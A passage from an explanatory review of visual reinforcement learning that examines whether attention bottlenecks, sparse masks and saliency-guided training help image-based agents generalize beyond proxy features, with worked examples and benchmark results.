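# Reinforcement learning agents trained to rely on their own attention, and whether this makes them generalize

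## How an image-based agent comes to rely on the wrong pixels

Visual reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to act based on images. At each step, the agent receives an image, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. Over hundreds of thousands of steps, it learns which actions bring high rewards. Researchers use the method for video games, simulated walking bodies and robot arms.

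Image-based agents often fail when the picture changes in ways that don't affect the task. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained a standard agent on a simple platform game and then changed only how the game looks. New backgrounds, lighting or colour filters often made the agent's success rate collapse, while a new look for the character it controls did comparatively little harm. Robot policies built on large vision-language models have the same weakness. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the incidental cues these policies can pick up.

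Some methods try to stop an agent from relying on the wrong pixels by training it to depend on a small part of each image, which its own network selects without human annotation. The designers of these agents report that they keep working when backgrounds, colours or levels change. It is less clear whether the selection is the reason.

### Reward, return and the critic

The state *s* is the situation the agent is in, for example the joint angles and speeds of a simulated walker. An action *a* is what the agent does next, such as applying a torque at each joint. After each action, the agent receives a reward *r* and the environment moves to a new state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward *k* steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.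 *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) uses these standard definitions. An image-based agent receives only images of the state, usually a stack of a few recent frames from which it can recover speeds. Many papers also write *s* for the image.

Q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. The critic, or Q-network, estimates it, and a second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Most of the methods at issue build on one such pair, soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe. SAC rewards the actor for randomness as well as for success, which keeps it exploring; a temperature α sets the size of that bonus. Its critic learns from the Bellman principle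 that the value of acting now should equal the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. The loss is

½ (Q(s,a) − y)², with y = r + γ [Q̄(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the target *y* steady.

Suppose the critic estimates the value of a step forward at 48, and the walker earns a reward of 1 for taking it. The slow copy estimates the value of the next state and action at 50, the randomness bonus is 0.2, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 50.2 = 50.7, so the critic's estimate was 2.7 too low and the loss is about 3.6. If the critic were a lookup table with a learning rate of 0.1, the entry would rise from 48 to 48.27. Because the critic is a neural network, training instead adjusts its weights so that the same image yields a slightly higher number.

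The loss has no term for which part of the image the agent used to make its prediction. If a patch of sky predicts the target as well as the walker's knee does, relying on the sky lowers the error just as much.

### Observational overfitting

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent overfits observationally when it ties reward to image features that are irrelevant to how the task works. Their main example is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the agent earned reward for moving right. They trained it on 47 levels until it reached a reward of 5,000, then tested it on 11 unseen levels. A map of the pixels that most affected the agent's output highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top-left corner, along with clouds and background textures. The timer advances and the scenery scrolls backward as the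 character moves forward, so both correlate with progress.

Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a training reward of 5,000. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network architecture and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of 40. These gains of roughly a tenth are real but modest, and agents could still exploit the clouds and textures. The timer is called a proxy feature because it predicts reward in training but may not do so elsewhere. The platforms and enemies around Sonic are the intended features, which the designers want the agent's behaviour to depend on.

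A simplified example from the same paper shows why training does not correct this. The observation has two blocks, W_c·s and W_θ·s, where s is the state. The first block is the same in every level, and the second represents the background, which changes from level to level. Each block contains the whole state, so if the best action is P·s, a controller can read the state from the first block, from the second, or from a mixture with shares λ and 1 − λ. On a single training level the mixture outputs λP·s + (1 − λ)P·s = P·s whatever λ is, so every mixture earns the same reward. On a new level the second term is wrong because the background block has changed, and only λ = 1 still works. Song and colleagues proved for a one-step version that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot remove the background component from a randomly initialized controller. In their simulations, the drop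 in performance on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the background's size.

### Attention maps, saliency maps and masks

Attention maps, saliency maps and masks are three kinds of grid that come up constantly in this literature and are easy to confuse. An attention map consists of weights that the network computes while choosing an action. They set how much each part of the frame counts, so changing them can change the action. A saliency map measures how strongly each pixel affects a trained network's output. It is computed after the network's decision and doesn't affect it. A mask is a grid of numbers from 0 to 1 that multiplies the image, so a pixel under a 0 turns black and a pixel under a 1 stays the same. The invented numbers below illustrate all three for one frame of a walking task, which shows a two-legged figure on a floor, with its shadow beside it and sky behind.

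| Part of the frame | Attention weight | Saliency | Mask that keeps the most salient third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Shadow | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The shadow has a small attention weight here but high saliency, which can happen because later layers may amplify an input that received a small weight. The mask is made from the saliency column, so it hides the knee and keeps the shadow. This is the correct result, because a mask made this way preserves whatever the network already relied on, good or bad.

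The usual saliency map is a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced it for image classifiers, starting from the case of a linear score, where the size of each pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. For a colour image they took the largest magnitude across the colour channels. To get a map for a reinforcement learning agent, one puts the critic in place of the classifier:

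M(Q,s,a) = ∂Q(s,a)/∂s.

With the invented numbers and a positive derivative, brightening the shadow pixel by 0.01 would raise the critic's estimate by about 0.03. This approximation holds only for small changes, so it is unreliable when a video replaces the entire sky.

Saliency-guided Q-networks, which train an agent on its own saliency maps, use a variant of backpropagation called guided backpropagation. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues introduced these networks in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Guided and ordinary backpropagation differ at the network's rectifier units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives both rules. In ordinary backpropagation, a unit passes back the gradient it receives if its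 input was positive. In guided backpropagation, the gradient must also be positive. A unit with input 2 and an incoming gradient of −0.5 therefore passes back −0.5 under the ordinary rule and 0 under the guided one. The guided rule produces cleaner maps because it removes signals from units that pull the output down, but the maps no longer show the derivative. Springenberg and colleagues, who proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), note that it computes "an imputed version" rather than a true gradient.

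Saliency maps can reveal that an agent relies on a planted shortcut. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" encoding an expert's most likely action to the top of Atari frames, then trained agents to imitate the expert. Their saliency maps clearly distinguished these agents from controls whose hints were random. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen raised doubts about whether such maps can be trusted when nobody has planted a shortcut.

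### Measuring the failure

The generalization gap is the return in the training environment minus the return in unseen ones. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) takes the absolute value of this gap and calls a policy visually general when it stays below a small threshold. But as Cherepanov and colleagues point out, an agent that fails in both places also has a small gap. For example, in Bertoin and colleagues' runs on a task where a simulated walker has to walk, plain SAC averaged 287 in training and 245 with a changed background. That is a gap of 42, on a task where better agents score above 900.

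A changed background and a changed level pose different problems. A new background changes only the rendering, while the states, the rewards and the effects of actions stay the same. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that for agents without memory, this amounts to a change of policy in an unchanged task. If an agent jumps at a ledge 95% of the time against the training background but 40% of the time against a new one, it is in effect playing the same game with a worse policy, and the whole loss comes from how it reads the image. In a new level, the ledges themselves have moved, and the agent may see them perfectly well but lack the skill to clear them. A mask that hides the scenery directly addresses the first problem but can at best help indirectly with the second.

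The standard test for changed backgrounds is the DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark, which Hansen and Wang (2020) built on a set of simulated physics tasks in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*. The agent trains for 500,000 steps in one environment whose appearance never changes, then faces four test sets. Two randomize the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body, one mildly and the other strongly. The third, video easy, replaces only the sky with natural video. The fourth, video hard, replaces the entire background, including the ground and the shadows. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the best agents score close to 1,000. On the walking task, an agent trained with random cropping as its only image augmentation scored 606 on video easy and 56 on video hard.

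Hansen and Wang found that their baseline agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in training and be missing at test time. This is consistent with the drop from 606 to 56 but may not fully explain it, because a walking agent has reason to use the ground. When Stone, Ramirez and colleagues put videos behind the same family of tasks in *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021), they made the floor transparent in most tasks but left it solid in the walking ones, where they judged it relevant. A low score on video hard can therefore reflect both the loss of a proxy feature and the loss of something the agent was right to use. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a successor benchmark that adds rotated and shifted images.

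The Distracting Control Suite varies camera position, object colours and background video, each on a scale from 0 to 1, either fixed for an episode or moving throughout it. The easy setting uses 0.1 for camera and colour with four background videos, and the medium setting uses 0.2 with eight. In both, agents are also trained with the distractions. Stone and colleagues also tested agents that had trained on clean images. The best of them lost half their score at a colour change of 0.6, a camera change of 0.2, or a blend of less than 0.1 of video into the original sky. Combining distractions did more damage than their separate effects would predict. In the easy setting with moving distractions, one method kept 80% of its score under camera changes, 97% under colour changes and 87% under background changes. With all three at once it kept 42%, compared with the 68% expected if the effects were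 independent.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, the usual test of how agents handle changed levels. It consists of 16 small video games with randomly generated levels that vary in layout, artwork and object placement. The agent trains on 200 levels at the easy difficulty, or 500 at the hard one, and is tested on levels drawn from the full range. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Because artwork and layout change together, a poor Procgen score could mean either that the agent misread the picture or that it never learned the skill.

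### The question in dispute

Nobody contests that agents pick up proxy features. The argument is over what stops them, and four answers are in play.

The simplest argument for narrowing an agent's input is that an agent that can use only a few features has fewer accidental correlations to learn. Echchahed and Castro give this as a reason to expect sparse representations to generalize better. Bertoin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the agent's own saliency is a good guide to which pixels to keep. They acknowledge that this assumes the early saliency maps are reasonably good.

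The saliency-guided method's gains may instead come from data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, such as copies blended with unrelated photographs. Hansen, Su and Wang got competitive results on video hard this way, without a saliency mask, in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021). Since the saliency-guided method also augments its images, its gains do not by themselves show that saliency produced them. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) points out that, with augmentation, how well an agent generalizes depends heavily on which alterations its designers choose.

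The remaining answer is that the right regions must come from outside the agent. Zelezetsky and colleagues list methods that take them from human judgements of what matters, a general-purpose segmentation model, or depth. An outside source would help in *Sonic*, because the agent's saliency map highlighted the timer, and a mask made from that map would have kept it.

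## Attention bottlenecks that let the agent act on a few patches

An attention bottleneck is a network design that passes only the few inputs ranked highest by the agent's own attention to the part of the network that chooses actions. The training loss doesn't discourage the agent from relying on proxy features such as the *Sonic* timer. A bottleneck keeps the same loss but makes every action depend on a handful of numbers. If the bottleneck always excludes the clouds, the agent can't learn that they predict reward.

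An agent with an attention bottleneck has the form π(f(s)), where f picks out a few inputs from the image s and π turns them into an action. If a change to the image leaves f(s) the same, the action stays exactly the same, however drastic the change looks to a person. Training on varied images cannot guarantee this. The weak point is f, which the agent learns from the same training images. In Song and colleagues' two-block example, a bottleneck earns the same training reward whether it passes only the unchanging block, which forces λ = 1, or only the background block, which forces λ = 0.

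### How AttentionAgent chooses ten patches

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) introduces AttentionAgent, the clearest example of an attention bottleneck. The agent shrinks each frame to 96 × 96 pixels and slides a 7 × 7 window across it in steps of 4 pixels. The window fits in 23 positions along each side, which makes 23² = 529 overlapping patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 147 numbers.

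The agent then scores every pair of patches. One learned matrix turns the 147 numbers of a patch into 4 numbers called its key, and another turns them into 4 numbers called its query. With all the keys in a table K and all the queries in a table Q, the attention matrix is

A = softmax(KQᵀ/√147).

Entry (i, j) of KQᵀ is the dot product of patch i's key and patch j's query. The softmax exponentiates the scaled entries and divides each result by its row's sum, so every row of A contains positive numbers that add up to 1. Most attention networks scale by dividing by the square root of the key length, which would be √4 here, but the learned matrices can compensate for the difference.

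Tang and colleagues describe A as the result of a vote. Row i shows how patch i splits one vote among all the patches, including itself, and the sum of column j is the number of votes patch j receives. In an invented example with three patches from a racing game, the scaled scores in the first row are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the first patch gives 0.6 of its vote to itself, 0.3 to the second patch and 0.1 to the third. The other rows work the same way.

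| Vote from | To the kerb | To the road edge | To the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Road edge | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total votes | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

An agent that keeps one patch would keep the kerb. It then passes on only the position of the patch's centre, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and discards the pixels. A centre 24 pixels down and 48 across becomes (0.25, 0.5). AttentionAgent keeps the ten patches with the most votes, so its controller receives 20 numbers per frame. The controller is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 16 units, which carries information from one frame to the next. The agent needs this because a single frame does not show speed.

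If repainting the grass changes the totals to 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8, the kerb still gets the most votes, the controller still receives (0.25, 0.5), and the car steers exactly as before. A more drastic repainting might give the grass 1.3 votes and the kerb 1.0. The controller would then receive the position of a piece of grass, with no sign that it isn't a kerb. We would therefore expect this design to tolerate small changes and fail suddenly under large ones.

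The agent has 3,667 parameters: 592 for the keys, 592 for the queries and 2,483 for the controller. Sorting patches and keeping only the top ten has no useful gradient, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES. It draws 256 candidate sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each one by playing the game (16 times per candidate in the racing task), then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the best candidates. To do this, it keeps a 3,667 × 3,667 table of how each pair of parameters varies together. A table that size is feasible, but a conventional network with 450,000 parameters would need one with about 200 billion entries.

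### Tests on altered games

Tang and colleagues used two games. In CarRacing, the agent sees a track from above, loses 0.1 points per step and can earn 1,000 points, divided among the tiles of the track. A score of 914 corresponds to completing the track in about 860 steps. In DoomTakeCover, monsters throw fireballs across a room and the agent earns a point for each step it survives, up to 2,100.

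They trained the agent on the original games and then altered how the games looked. In CarRacing, they shifted the colours of the road and the grass, put black bars down both sides of the window, or placed a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car. They compared AttentionAgent with three other agents. The first used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains by gradient descent. The second, a world-model agent, acts on a compressed code its network learned by reconstructing frames. The third has the same architecture as the second, but a genetic algorithm evolved all of it for reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 100 episodes.

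| Agent | Original | New colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |

AttentionAgent lost about 5% of its score under new colours and 2% or less under the other changes. PPO lost 42% under new colours and 29% with the bars, but only 1% with the blob, so the blob test doesn't distinguish the two agents. PPO's standard deviation of 464 under new colours suggests that it drove well in some episodes and hardly at all in others, perhaps depending on which colours came up.

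In DoomTakeCover, AttentionAgent scored 1,125 in the original room, 934 with higher walls, 1,120 with a new floor texture and 1,035 with a block of text near the top of the screen. The world-model agent scored 959 in the original room and between 218 and 243 in the three modified versions.

The patches look sensible. The highest-ranked ones in CarRacing contained the red and white markers at the turns, and those in DoomTakeCover contained fire. Patches with almost no votes were mostly featureless. The agent also gave high ranks to patches on the status panel at the bottom of the Doom screen, particularly the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used these as fixed points for judging the agent's distance to the fireballs.

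### What else could explain the scores

Apart from its bottleneck, AttentionAgent differs from the other agents in that its controller receives the positions of patches but not their contents, so it can't react directly to colour. Discarding appearance may have mattered more than keeping only ten patches. Tang and colleagues mention that the agent could pass on other features, such as colour histograms or convolutional features, but they used only positions.

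AttentionAgent's controller is also tiny, which leaves little room for storing accidental correlations, and it was trained by evolution, while PPO was trained by gradient descent. The genetic-algorithm agent was also trained by evolution, and its score still fell to 442 under new colours and 675 with the bars, so evolution alone does not make an agent robust. But its network is about 1,300 times the size of AttentionAgent's, so the effect of size remains open.

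The choice of tests also favoured the design. Tang and colleagues write that their modifications "are catered to attention-based methods" and that they left the objects of interest unchanged. They took the other agents from published code and trained models. The standard deviations in the table describe variation between episodes of a trained agent, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs of AttentionAgent.

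Tang and Ha, two of the same researchers, ran a harder test a year later in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), replacing the grass in CarRacing with four different pictures. AttentionAgent scored 901 on the original track and −81, −57, −107 and −56 on the new ones. This is close to total failure, since a car that covers no track in 1,000 steps scores −100. The voting example gives reason to expect this, because grass fills much of the frame and every patch's total includes the votes of the grass patches. Tang and colleagues had already found that a decoy lane or random noise could draw the selection away from the road.

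Tang and Ha then kept the bottleneck and added network randomization, a kind of data augmentation that passes the image through a randomly initialized layer. This agent scored 885 on the original track and −51, 709, 656 and 122 with the four pictures. Randomization without the bottleneck scored only 480 on the original track, but still scored 356 and 533 on the two pictures where the combination did best. Tang and Ha's own method puts another attention layer in front of the bottleneck. The layer processes each patch separately, in any order, using the change since the last frame and the agent's previous action. This agent scored 801 on the original track and 646, 503, 661 and 171 with the pictures. In both cases the agent still acted on ten selected items, but changing the information used to select them took it from failing completely to driving fairly well on most of the pictures.

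Another problem with the Doom result is that an agent can score well without attending to the fireballs. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) replaced the square patches with regions of uniform colour and passed on the position of only one region. Its agent, with 1,406 parameters, scored 910 in CarRacing and 931 in DoomTakeCover. The patch-based agent, retrained for the paper on the same reduced budget, scored 889 and 959. In DoomTakeCover, the region-based agent ignored the fireballs. It tracked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the agent's current position.

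Pinto and Tavares suspect that the patch-based agent's controller does much the same, even though its patches cover the fireballs. If so, a new floor texture would do little harm, because the agent barely uses what it sees. They did not test this directly, and a version of their agent that kept ten regions, which scored 1,193, seemed to react more to fireballs. Still, the selected patches show what information the controller had, and it is easy to overestimate from them how much it used.

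### The mask has to generalize too

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen et al., 2026) argues that this weakness applies to learned masks in general. To help the policy π work on unseen images, many methods multiply the image s, pixel by pixel, by a learned mask M(s), giving π(M(s) ⊙ s). But M is also a neural network trained on the same limited set of images, so it may pass the wrong pixels to π when the image is new. Adding a mask therefore moves the generalization problem from the policy to the mask, unless there is some reason to expect the mask to generalize better.

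Horsch and colleagues propose that each decision to hide something should itself depend on few inputs. An ordinary mask network computes each mask value from the entire image. Their method instead puts gates on the connections inside an attention network, where each first-layer gate depends on only two inputs.

Suppose an attention network works on 64 tokens from an image, each a list of features describing one region. A new level changes 40 of the tokens and leaves 24 unchanged. With a whole-image mask, all 64 mask values may change, including those for the unchanged tokens. With pairwise gates, the 24 × 24 = 576 gates between unchanged tokens keep the same probabilities of opening, but the probabilities for gates that involve a changed token may change. The argument therefore applies better to new scenery far from the agent than to a change in the agent's own appearance.

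In later layers, each token already contains information from other tokens, so a gate there can depend indirectly on many inputs. Sparse gates in the early layers limit that number. Horsch and colleagues therefore need sparsity throughout the network and train the gates together with the policy.

#### Gates, paths and the sparsity loss

The agent first runs a convolutional network (CNN), which applies small filters across the image, and labels each resulting token with its location. Attention layers then relate the tokens to one another, a last attention step combines them into one output, and the policy chooses an action from it. In layer *l*, the gate between tokens i and j is open with probability

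P(M^l_ij = 1) = σ((Q_m K_mᵀ)_ij + β).

Q_m and K_m are queries and keys used only for the gates, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how many gates are open at the start. A combined score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The network draws each gate at random as 0 or 1 and divides attention among the open connections only. A random draw has no gradient, so training uses a standard smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax trick.

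Ordinary attention would not limit the agent to a few patches, because a softmax never gives an exact zero. Even a weight of 0.01 lets through information that later layers can amplify. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) made this argument in *SPARTAN* for networks that predict how objects move. A network with soft attention can predict well while keeping some weight on irrelevant objects, so the size of a weight doesn't reliably show whether an object matters. They introduced random binary gates to address this problem, and Horsch and colleagues adapted them.

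Closing a gate in one layer does not cut two tokens off from each other if information can take a detour through a third. Lei and colleagues therefore count paths through the whole network with the matrix

Ā = (M^L + I) … (M² + I)(M¹ + I).

M^l holds the gates of layer *l*, and the identity matrix I represents each layer also passing every token directly to the next. Suppose there are two layers and three tokens, and the only open gates let token 2 receive information from token 1 in layer 1, and token 3 receive information from token 2 in layer 2. Neither layer connects token 1 to token 3, but the product M²M¹ has a 1 in row 3, column 1, so Ā includes the indirect path.

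Horsch and colleagues extend the count through the final combining step, call the total |A_out|, and add the following loss to training:

L_mask = E[(α − |A_out|/μ)²].

Here μ is the largest possible number of paths and α is the fraction the designers want open, 0.05 by default. If 8% of the paths are open, the loss is (0.05 − 0.08)² = 0.0009. Because the difference is squared, the loss also pushes the fraction up when it is too low. The loss controls only how many paths stay open, and the agent learns from reward which ones to open.

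An α of 0.05 applies to paths through the network, not to the share of the image the agent uses. A path through two attention layers and the combining step needs three open gates. If we ignore the direct connections, opening 37% of the gates at random would leave about 5% of the paths open (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). This restriction is looser than AttentionAgent's limit of ten patches out of 529, and the tokens keep their contents.

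#### Returns on unseen levels

Horsch and colleagues trained four agents on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games and tested them on 100 unseen levels. Training ran for 25 million steps, with 10 random seeds. All four agents used PPO with the same settings and the same CNN. The first fed the CNN's features to a plain network, and the second fed them to an attention network. The third combined the attention network with an ordinary soft mask over the pixels, using the mask network from MaDi, an earlier method. The fourth had the sparse gates.

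A return on an unseen level is hard to interpret unless we know what random play would earn. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random-play returns for eight Procgen games, six of which appear here. The evaluation set-up was different, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Game | CNN | Attention | Pixel mask | Sparse gates | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
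| Bigfish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 | 0.84 |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 | 0.47 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 | – |
| Starpilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 | 1.67 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 | 3.15 |
| Climber | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 | – |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 | – |
| Fruitbot | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 | −2.66 |
| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 | – |
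| Coinrun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 | 3.28 |

The sparse agent scored highest in nine of the ten games. In dodgeball its return was almost three times that of the ungated attention agent, 10.95 against 3.85, with standard errors of 0.30 and 0.69. In coinrun the difference was small, 8.84 against 8.42, and the plain CNN scored slightly higher than both. In heist the sparse agent scored about one point above Keshari's figure for random play and the other three agents scored below it, so the improvement there is less solid than it looks.

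The results across games broadly fit the idea behind the method. In dodgeball, the agent can usually choose its next move from its immediate surroundings. In a maze, the right turn may depend on a wall at the far end, so the method can hide less of the image. The gain there was only half a point.

The claim that ordinary masks generalize badly rests mainly on the pixel-mask agent, which scored lower than unmasked attention in six games and higher in four. Horsch and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of learning a mask that works on unseen images. But none of the ten differences exceeds twice the combined standard error, so it is safer to conclude that the pixel mask made no detectable difference.

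Either a mask that fails on new levels or one that never hid much would produce this result. Only the sparse agent had a loss that forced it to remove a set amount of information, so the comparison changes both where the mask acts and how much it must hide. Testing a pixel mask with its own sparsity target would separate the two effects. Horsch and colleagues also show attention maps from an unseen dodgeball level, where the pixel-mask agent focused partly on regions with no evident meaning and the sparse agent focused on the area it was facing. These maps illustrate the claim, but they come from single frames.

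This experiment is much better controlled than the one with AttentionAgent, because the agents share the same training algorithm, image encoder and information in each token. But the sparse agent's advantage has other possible explanations. Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the settings for each game could bring the other agents closer. The sparse agent also scored higher on the training levels of nearly every game, so part of its advantage may come from having learned more. And drawing gates at random adds noise to training, as dropout does, which can itself reduce overfitting.

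### Bottlenecks in robot control

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from robots that learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by reward. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) added one attention layer to vision networks that other groups had trained on large image collections, leaving those networks unchanged. The layer uses a single learned query to score every patch of the image, then averages the patches' features, weighted by score. The attention is soft, so every patch contributes at least slightly to the average.

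A robot arm had to pick up a small box and put it in a can, with 20 attempts per condition. In the scene from the demonstrations, it succeeded 87.5% of the time without the attention layer and 85% with it. With unfamiliar objects on the table, it succeeded 17.5% of the time without the layer and 75% with it. In a smaller pushing experiment with new objects or lighting, success was 0% without the layer and 100% with it. Image augmentation doesn't explain the gap, since neither version trained on augmented images, nor does better learning of the basic task, since both did about equally well in the familiar scene. Both explanations are hard to exclude in other studies. However, the number of attempts is small, and the result may not carry over to agents that learn from reward, which have no expert to show them which actions are right.

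The same study shows that narrowing the input is not enough to make an agent robust. In simulation, Tsagkas and colleagues tried spatial softmax, which reduces each feature channel to the average position where it is active. Like AttentionAgent, it passes on only coordinates. It slightly improved success in familiar scenes, but under new lighting and table textures it did worse than leaving the layer out for 11 of the 14 vision networks. Spatial softmax has no learned query to favour one object over another, so a salient distractor can shift the averages. This result counts against the idea that AttentionAgent was robust merely because it discarded appearance.

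TokenLearner, which computes its attention maps from the image's own features, also did badly. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that these maps become unstable when the scene changes, whereas a fixed query always targets the same content. Horsch and colleagues make a similar argument about masks, but neither group tested the explanation in isolation.

A bottleneck can also be too narrow for the scene. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado et al., 2026) compressed each image into 10 "slots" that compete to represent different objects, whereas a comparable network passes on 196 patches. The robots, trained by imitation, coped better with new lighting, textures and clutter. But when a scene had more objects than slots, several objects merged into one slot and the policy could no longer tell them apart. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement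 Learning* (2025) similarly limits how many objects the agent considers at a time when planning, and finds better generalization in purpose-built environments that share the same underlying rules.

An experiment on the video game Pong suggests that generalization depends on what an agent's input contains, not just on its size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) used an outside object detector, instead of the agent's own attention, to decide what the agent sees. Pong agents often learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When the opponent stopped moving while the ball travelled toward the agent, an agent trained on full frames fell from a perfect 21 to −4, while one that saw only the pixels of detected objects scored 20. An agent that received a short list of object properties, which still included the opponent's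 position, had by far the smallest input and scored −21, the worst possible result.

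## Saliency-guided Q-learning

Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) change the training rather than narrowing the input as an attention bottleneck does. Two added losses push the agent to depend on a small part of each image, but the trained agent still acts on full frames. Any pixel can therefore affect the action, so SGQN lacks the guarantee that a bottleneck provides. However, the method works with any algorithm that trains a critic. Bertoin and colleagues built their version on SAC.

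### The mask and the consistency loss

SGQN turns the critic's saliency map into a mask M that is 1 at the most salient pixels and 0 elsewhere. A quantile ρ sets the cut-off. Bertoin and colleagues used ρ = 0.95 for tasks where the moving body fills much of the frame, which keeps the top 5% of pixels, or about 350 of the 7,056 in an 84 × 84 frame. For tasks with smaller objects they used 0.98, which keeps about 140.

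The consistency loss compares the critic's estimate for the full image with its estimate for the masked one:

L_C = E[(Q(s,a) − Q(s⊙M,a))²].

Here s⊙M is the masked image, and E averages over a batch of stored images and actions. The critic minimizes L_Q + λL_C, where L_Q is its usual loss and λ weights the new term.

An invented example has a four-pixel image and a linear critic, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Each pixel's saliency is then its weight. A mask that keeps the most salient half of the pixels gives the following:

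| Pixel | Brightness | Weight (saliency) | Contribution to Q | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Shadow | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 1 |
| Floor | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The full image has an estimated value of 44 and the masked image one of 38, so the consistency loss is (44 − 38)² = 36. With λ = 0.5, it adds 18 to the critic's loss. One step of gradient descent on the consistency loss, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers the sky's weight from 5 to 4.04 and the floor's from 10 to 9.76. The weights of the knee and the shadow stay the same because these pixels contribute equally to both estimates. The consistency loss falls to about 27.

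A critic that gave every image the same value would have zero consistency loss, but it would be useless. The usual critic loss prevents this by pulling the estimate for the full image toward its target. If the target is 44, training ends with the sky and floor contributing nothing and the knee and shadow together contributing 44, in any proportion. The consistency loss makes the critic depend on fewer pixels, but it doesn't favour the knee over the shadow, and video hard removes the shadow.

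### The origin of the loss in image classification

The consistency loss adapts a method that Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, designed for classifiers. They wanted cleaner saliency maps. For each training input X, their procedure finds the features with the smallest gradients, replaces them to make a masked input X̃, and minimizes

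L(f(X),y) + λ D_KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃)).

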